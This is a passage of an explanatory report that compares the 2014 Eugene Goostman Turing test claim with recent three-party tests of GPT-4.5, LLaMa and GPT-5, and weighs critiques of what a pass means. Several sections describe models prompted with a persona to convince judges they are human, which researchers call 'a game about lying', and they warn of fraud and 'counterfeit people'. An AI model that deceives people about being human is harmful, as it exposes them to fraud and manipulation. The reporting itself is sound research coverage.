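|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 73% | 69% | 76% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 56% | 45% | 65% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, minimal prompt | 38% | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5, minimal prompt | 36% | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o, minimal prompt | 21% | 17% | 25% |

GPT-4.5 with the persona scored significantly above 50% in both groups, so its result doesn't depend on failing to find a difference. Judges chose it as the human over the real person nearly three times out of four. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 lost most of its rounds, and GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA. In the two-party format, GPT-4o had reached 77% with a persona. The prompt therefore plausibly explains much of the gap between this study and Temtsin's, although the models and laboratory conditions also differed.

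The students were harder to fool. Jones and Bergen suggest that the students could use what they had in common with the human witness, such as the latest slang or places to have lunch on campus. Judges made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or tried a stock trick for overriding a model's instructions, but few did either. Knowing about language models did not make judges reliably more accurate.

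The median conversation in the five-minute study had eight messages, about four from each side, whereas Eugene had given just under six replies on average in the Royal Society contest. On length alone, the study was no stricter than the contest.

Jones and Bergen therefore preregistered a further study in which every game lasted the full 15 minutes. The 205 Prolific participants played 396 games, with a median of 22 messages per conversation. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, so they used GPT-5 instead, with the same persona. GPT-5 won 59% of its games, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%. Both language models passed at the 50% mark, and GPT-5's score was marginally above it.

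The extra time may have helped the judges a little. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 are different models, so comparing their scores can't show whether it did, but both studies also tested LLaMa and ELIZA. Among Prolific workers, LLaMa's score fell from 65% to 56% and ELIZA's from 27% to 17%, though neither drop is statistically significant on its own. In the five-minute games, judges were also more accurate about LLaMa when the conversation lasted longer. An hour-long game might bring LLaMa's score below 50%, but neither study tested one.

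### Other recent tests

Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues ran a much larger study, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, with 72,191 short tests and 1,916 human judges, on tasks that ranged from captioning pictures to conversation. In the conversation task, the judges read finished exchanges and did not take part in them. They recognised 66% of the human contributions and 47% of the machine ones, an average of about 57%. Several of the nine models were old and weak by then, and one of the hardest to detect was Blenderbot, a chatbot that predates ChatGPT.

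When judges could put their own questions to a human and GPT-3.5 side by side, they identified the machine every time. There were only ten such conversations, according to Antipov (2026) in *Человечество провалило тест Тьюринга. Причём машины оказались умнее судей*, a Russian news report on the study's publication in Nature Human Behaviour in October 2026. Ten correct answers out of ten are compatible with a true accuracy of about 70%. GPT-3.5 also sometimes gave itself away by refusing to answer a question on the grounds that it was an AI. Zhang and colleagues then switched to Llama 3 70B with its safeguards disabled, and the judges made some mistakes over 188 trials. Their accuracy rose with the number of exchanges, which fits the small effect of time in Jones and Bergen's data.

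*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), a preregistered Finnish study, tested whether a less widely spoken language would make a model easier to detect. After 36 games, 17 judges had identified the machine, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. The researchers had predicted that judges would beat chance, but the judges did not. With so few games, their true accuracy could still be about 60%. Under the Royal Society's rule for undecided judges, the model would have scored 53%.

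Speech is still harder to imitate than text. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges were right about 84% of the spoken dialogues between a person and a machine. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) put 17 people and 19 language models into group discussions in which everyone was both judge and witness. Participants sometimes took models for people, but the groups were too small to give a useful pass rate.

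### Comparison with 2014

The table sets Eugene's result beside the main tests of language models. For each study it gives the best-scoring model.

| Witness and year of test or first report | Format | Verdicts on it | Controls | Preregistered | Pass mark | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eugene, 2014 | Side by side, 5 min for both | 30 | Humans, four other programs | No | 30% | 33% |
| GPT-4, 2023 | Two-party, 5 min | 855 | Humans, ELIZA | No | Several discussed | 49.7% |
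| GPT-4, 2024 | Two-party, 5 min | About 100 | Humans, ELIZA | Yes | 50% | 54% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, 2025 | Three-party, no limit | 37 | Man imitating a woman | Yes | The man's score (57%) | 3% |
| GPT-4.5, 2025 | Three-party, 5 min | 254 | ELIZA | Yes | 50% | 73% |
| GPT-5, 2026 | Three-party, 15 min | 150 | ELIZA | Yes | 50% | 59% |

ELIZA's 22% or 23% is not far below Eugene's 33%, and the gap depends on how unsure judges are counted. If the four unsure judges are not counted as fooled, Eugene's figure falls to six out of 30, or 20%, slightly below ELIZA's in the two-party tests. By the accuracy formula, judges in 2014 were right about 72% of the time across Eugene and the hidden humans, counting "unsure" as a mistake, compared with 73% for ELIZA and the humans in 2024.

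Eugene's score is no evidence that it was more convincing than ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, but it doesn't establish that Eugene was no better either. Its six out of 30 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 8% to 39%. Eugene's judges were allowed to be unsure, and they saw a person alongside it, which judges in the two-party tests did not. Expectations also changed after 2014, when nobody had used ChatGPT and a rude or evasive answer suggested a bad program. By the time of the three-party study, some judges picked ELIZA as the human because they didn't think an AI would be so rude. ELIZA might therefore have done worse at the Royal Society, and Eugene might do better now.

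### References to Eugene in the new studies

Jones and Bergen don't name Eugene in the main text of any of these papers. In 2024 they wrote that no controlled experiment had yet shown a machine passing the test, and in 2026 that none of the attempts of the previous 75 years had succeeded. This amounts to rejecting the 2014 claim without discussing it. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on language models that imitate particular people, also states that for decades no system convincingly succeeded, and distinguishes Turing's forecast from his criterion.

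The one documented link between Eugene and these experiments is a 2016 editorial by Marcus, Rossi and Veloso, which used Eugene as its example of how the test can be gamed. Jones and Bergen cited it in 2023 and 2024 for the objection that the test is too easy because people credit simple programs with human qualities. In 2024 they also explained that they had included ELIZA partly to answer this objection. So an argument that Eugene helped make famous influenced the design of the later experiments. But both papers also cite the philosopher Keith Gunderson, who had made the objection in 1964, and the 2026 paper cites Gunderson and a 1995 paper by Hayes and Ford but not the editorial. Jones and Bergen would probably have needed a weak baseline even without Eugene.

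Temtsin and colleagues write that the organisers of Eugene's test mistook Turing's prediction for a scoring rule. They also see a "strong resemblance" between Eugene's persona, a Ukrainian boy, and the young persona that GPT-4 played in 2024, and they suspect that GPT-4 passed because of its persona. The resemblance is real, but there is no sign that Jones and Bergen copied Eugene. They say they developed the prompt by trying many versions on the public website, reading the transcripts and keeping what worked.

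## Whether the objections of 2014 apply to language models

Gary Marcus thinks the objections of 2014 apply to language models. In April 2025, soon after Jones and Bergen posted their five-minute results, he wrote that ELIZA, Eugene and GPT-4.5 all "prey on the human tendency to over-attribute intelligence" to systems with human mannerisms. He granted that GPT-4.5 was a better AI system, but still considered the test a measure of gullibility, as he had in 2014. He also mistakenly credited Eugene's author with the grand announcement of a milestone that would go down in history. Kevin Warwick had made that announcement, and Veselov, who created Eugene, had been far more modest.

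Some of Marcus's complaints concern the new study. He credits the researcher Toby Ord with quickly pointing out that the fine print made it less convincing, and adds that ChatGPT without the persona "gets beaten by ELIZA". That is roughly true of GPT-4o, which won 21% of its rounds to ELIZA's 23%, though a gap that small could easily be chance. But GPT-4.5 without the persona won 36%. Jones and Bergen found that it was not significantly better than ELIZA in either group of judges. With both groups combined, however, it won 50 of 141 rounds to ELIZA's 31 of 133, and chance alone would produce a gap that wide only about 3% of the time.

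Marcus also thought the bar was too low, because fooling many people for a few minutes doesn't mean that "you could fool a trained judge for hours". The 15-minute study has since weakened his point about time, as GPT-5 still won 59% of its games. His point about training stands, because Jones and Bergen didn't recruit experts. They suggest that future studies do so, and perhaps also pay judges for correct verdicts or let them practise with feedback.

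### The two personas

Eugene was 13 and wrote English as a second language. The character in Jones and Bergen's prompt is 19, introverted, familiar with internet culture and fond of slang. The prompt also tells the model to keep its replies very short and not to claim wide knowledge. Both characters give a judge reason to expect weaker answers, and the second also gives the judge very little text to assess. To that extent, Kurzweil's complaint about Eugene also applies to GPT-4.5.

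Eugene's age excused what the program could not do, though, whereas the 19-year-old's ignorance hides what GPT-4.5 can do. In 2014, a witness who didn't know how many legs a camel has was probably a machine, but by 2025 ignorance had become one of the better signs of a person. Jones and Bergen asked judges to explain their verdicts, and those who cited a lack of knowledge tended to be right. One judged a witness to be human because it "didn't know something that any AI should know". Turing foresaw a little of this, since he expected the machine to make deliberate arithmetic mistakes.

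Without the persona, GPT-4.5's win rate fell from 73% to 36%. Marcus's complaint that most current models are bland and sterile next to Eugene suggests a reason, though he did not intend it as one. Eugene once told him that it had read too many books to remember which ones, and that Sarah Palin was a robot. He thinks Eugene might beat ChatGPT in a direct contest. Nobody has tested this, but GPT-4o's failure to do better than ELIZA makes it more plausible.

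The judges' explanations also suggest that they relied heavily on how things were said. Linguistic style, such as a typo, was the most common reason, at 27%, followed by the flow of the conversation, at 23%. Many judges wrote only that they could "just tell". They cited knowledge and reasoning much less often. Jones and Bergen had found the same pattern with GPT-4 in 2024.

Judges were usually right when they based a verdict on how a witness handled questions, for instance that it "always asks question back". This clue would have worked well against Eugene, which asked where the judge was from in every round it won. Questions about human experiences were among the least useful. Jones and Bergen suspect that this is because models were trained on so much text about being in love or feeling the wind on one's face.

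### Whether tricks alone can win

One objection is that if a prompt can double a model's score, the credit may belong to whoever wrote the prompt. Jones and Bergen think this makes no real difference, because every program needs instructions of some kind, and a person wrote ELIZA's rules too. A language model with no prompt would fail for the trivial reason that it would admit to being an AI. Developers could also train the same behaviour into the model so that it needed no prompt, and the conclusions would be much the same.

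Most of Eugene's replies were canned, whereas GPT-4.5 had to apply a general description of a character to whatever the judge typed. This difference is a good answer to one objection from 2014.

But people did supply the strategy. Jones and Bergen compared five prompts on seven models and used the best combinations in the main study. They concede that the failures without the persona are significant, because the models could not work out how to behave even when the minimal prompt told them they were in a Turing test. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models can appear human but are perhaps less able "to figure out what it would take". Working that out is arguably the harder part of the task. Newer models may be able to do it, but Jones and Bergen tested GPT-5 only with the persona.

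Jones and Bergen use the three-party format to answer the objection that a machine can pass with superficial tricks. To pass, a machine has to seem more human than half of the real people it is compared with. They infer that a model cannot win by superficial tricks alone, though it might lose for superficial reasons.

Their own results for ELIZA make this hard to accept as it stands. ELIZA relies entirely on tricks, yet judges picked it as the human over a real person in nearly a quarter of its rounds, sometimes because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to fit their idea of an AI. Having a real person in the other window did not prevent this mistake.

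ELIZA lost more than three quarters of its rounds, but perhaps only because its tricks are old. Jones and Bergen explain GPT-4.5's success over real people by saying that judges compare a witness with their own ideas of humans and of AI. A machine can therefore win by fitting their idea of a human or by not fitting their idea of an AI. If they are right, the format does not prevent a program from winning most of its rounds through its manner.

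There is some evidence that GPT-4.5 did more than that. LLaMa had the same persona but won 56% of its rounds, while GPT-4.5 won 73%, so the instructions can't account for the whole score. The longer study also required the models to keep up the character for 15 minutes, on subjects the judge chose, which would be hard to do with a set of fixed rules. It would be easy to give ELIZA a bored teenager's slang and see how far its score rises, which would help to settle the matter. Jones and Bergen ran it only with its original therapist script.

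They also acknowledge that nobody coached the human witnesses, who might have done as well as the model if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old.

### What a pass means now

According to Bergen, the test increasingly measures humanlikeness. In 1950 intelligence may have looked like the main obstacle to passing for a person, so Turing imagined questions about chess and arithmetic. Computers have since become very good at both, and judges now look for other signs of a human. The effect of the persona supports Bergen's view. GPT-4.5's win rate doubled when it was prompted to play someone who knew less, although the model itself was the same.

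The Conversation's *AI is closer than ever to passing the Turing test for intelligence* proposed that passing the test is good evidence of intelligence, but failing it is not good evidence against intelligence. GPT-4.5's result of 36% supports the claim about failing, but the claim about passing is doubtful when so many judges decide by typos and tone. Jones was already cautious in 2024, when he told Communications of the ACM that the test might show a flexible social intelligence of the kind a customer service chatbot needs. In the same article, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell said that people had taken the idea of the test "too literally".

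Others still count a pass as evidence, but not on its own. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in Nature, open with GPT-4.5's 73% and conclude that language models already have general intelligence. (One of the four, the linguist Leon Bergen, is not the Benjamin Bergen who ran the Turing tests.) They sort the evidence into levels, which Erika Johnson describes in an article for the University of California. The lowest is adequate conversation, which they call Turing-test level. The second is expert achievements, such as gold medals at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving, and the third is revolutionary discoveries. In early 2026 they credited the best models with the first two levels. Their argument therefore depends little on the Turing test and mostly on achievements that don't involve pretending to be human.

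Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes the principle that "no single test is definitive, but evidence accumulates". In the comments below the article, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objects to inferring intelligence from behaviour. A large enough look-up table, which stores a reply to every possible input, could handle any typed conversation, and nobody would call it intelligent. Eugene was a crude approximation of such a table, and Aaronson found a gap in it with a question about a shoebox. Maudlin accepts that a complete table would not fit in the visible universe, but he considers this irrelevant because his point is conceptual. The example proves that good conversation doesn't guarantee intelligence, but good conversation could still be evidence of it. Maudlin himself takes the milder position that anyone weighing the evidence should include what they know about how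 the answers were produced.

In *AI and the human mind*, a reply in Nature, Alfredo Vannacci (2026) argues that there is no need to infer intelligence in language models, because engineers designed them to predict the next piece of text and this known mechanism is enough to explain what they do. He says that no such alternative explanation is available for humans. His argument works for Eugene, because anyone who read its list of patterns could see why it gave a particular reply. It works less well for GPT-4.5. Knowing that a model predicts text doesn't explain why it solved one problem and not another, and Vannacci admits that the model's internal complexity makes the steps hard to retrace. A behaviour can also be intelligent even if we can explain it. People would still be intelligent if neuroscientists fully explained how they do arithmetic.

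William Rapaport, a philosopher and computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, thinks that much of the disagreement comes from treating the Turing test as a single test. *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) borrows two terms from the philosopher Daniel Dennett: "friendly conversation", in which an ordinary person chats and notices nothing odd, and "aggressive probing", in which an expert looks for abilities that the program lacks. Rapaport says that a language model may pass the first and fail the second. The distinction also fits the 2014 dispute, in which judge 2 chatted about breakfast and Aaronson probed by asking about camels. Most of Jones and Bergen's judges made small talk too, so their results are better evidence about friendly conversation than about probing.

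Marcus thinks passing the test shows nothing about intelligence, and many others agree. In October 2025 researchers from several fields met in London to mark the 75th anniversary of Turing's paper. Communications of the ACM reports that they agreed to retire the test because people are too easily fooled. In *The next Turing tests* (Science, August 2026), Hernandez-Orallo, Collins and colleagues argue that evaluators should stop treating the imitation of humans as the goal. Pantsar notes in *Intelligence is not deception* (2025) that although virtually every AI textbook covers the test, reports of a program passing it have had relatively little effect.

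Marcus also wrote in his April 2025 essay that a lot was still missing from AI systems, "particularly around reasoning, planning, and common sense". Three months later, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils in which entrants must write out full proofs. His remark about reasoning is therefore out of date, at least for mathematics.

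His opinion of the Turing test holds up fairly well despite this. Graders check each step of a written proof, so a model gets no marks for an engaging manner. And a model that can write such proofs would have to hide that ability to play a 19-year-old who claims no wide knowledge.

### The test as a measure of deception

Warwick also thought Eugene's result mattered because of cybercrime. New Atlas' *Eugene Goostman chatbot claimed to have passed Turing Test* (2014) reports his warning that a computer able to pass for a person we trust is "a wake-up call to cybercrime". This was overblown as a warning about Eugene, because a program that keeps asking where someone lives after being told would be bad at conning people.

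Jones and Bergen give a similar warning with much better evidence. They describe the test as a direct measure of a model's ability to make people falsely believe it is a person. "The Turing test is a game about lying for the models," Jones told UC San Diego, adding that they seem to be really good at it. Bergen expects people to use such bots to obtain social security numbers, win votes and sell products. He and Jones also worry about "counterfeit people", a phrase they take from a 2023 essay by Dennett. They fear that simulated company could debase real company, as counterfeit money debases real currency. They cite nothing by Warwick, so his warning probably didn't influence theirs.

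Several objections from 2014 are weaker if the test measures a program's ability to deceive. A fraudster can choose any persona, most victims are not experts, and a few minutes may be enough. It makes little difference to the victim whether the program was intelligent or just had a good excuse for its mistakes.

A win rate is still a poor estimate of the danger. Judges know that one of the two witnesses is a machine, which makes them more suspicious than most people are online, so the test may understate how often a model would go unnoticed. But believing that a stranger is human takes much less trust than sending him money, and the judges had nothing to lose by being wrong. Jones and Bergen suggest tests of an hour or more to find out how well a model could sustain a long fraud.

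Warwick also called the test a vital tool for combating the threat. Jones and Bergen's data offer a little support for this. The judges who typed nonsense or tried to override a model's instructions were best at spotting machines, though perhaps only because sharper judges used these methods. Jones and Bergen propose teaching the methods to other people to see whether they improve.
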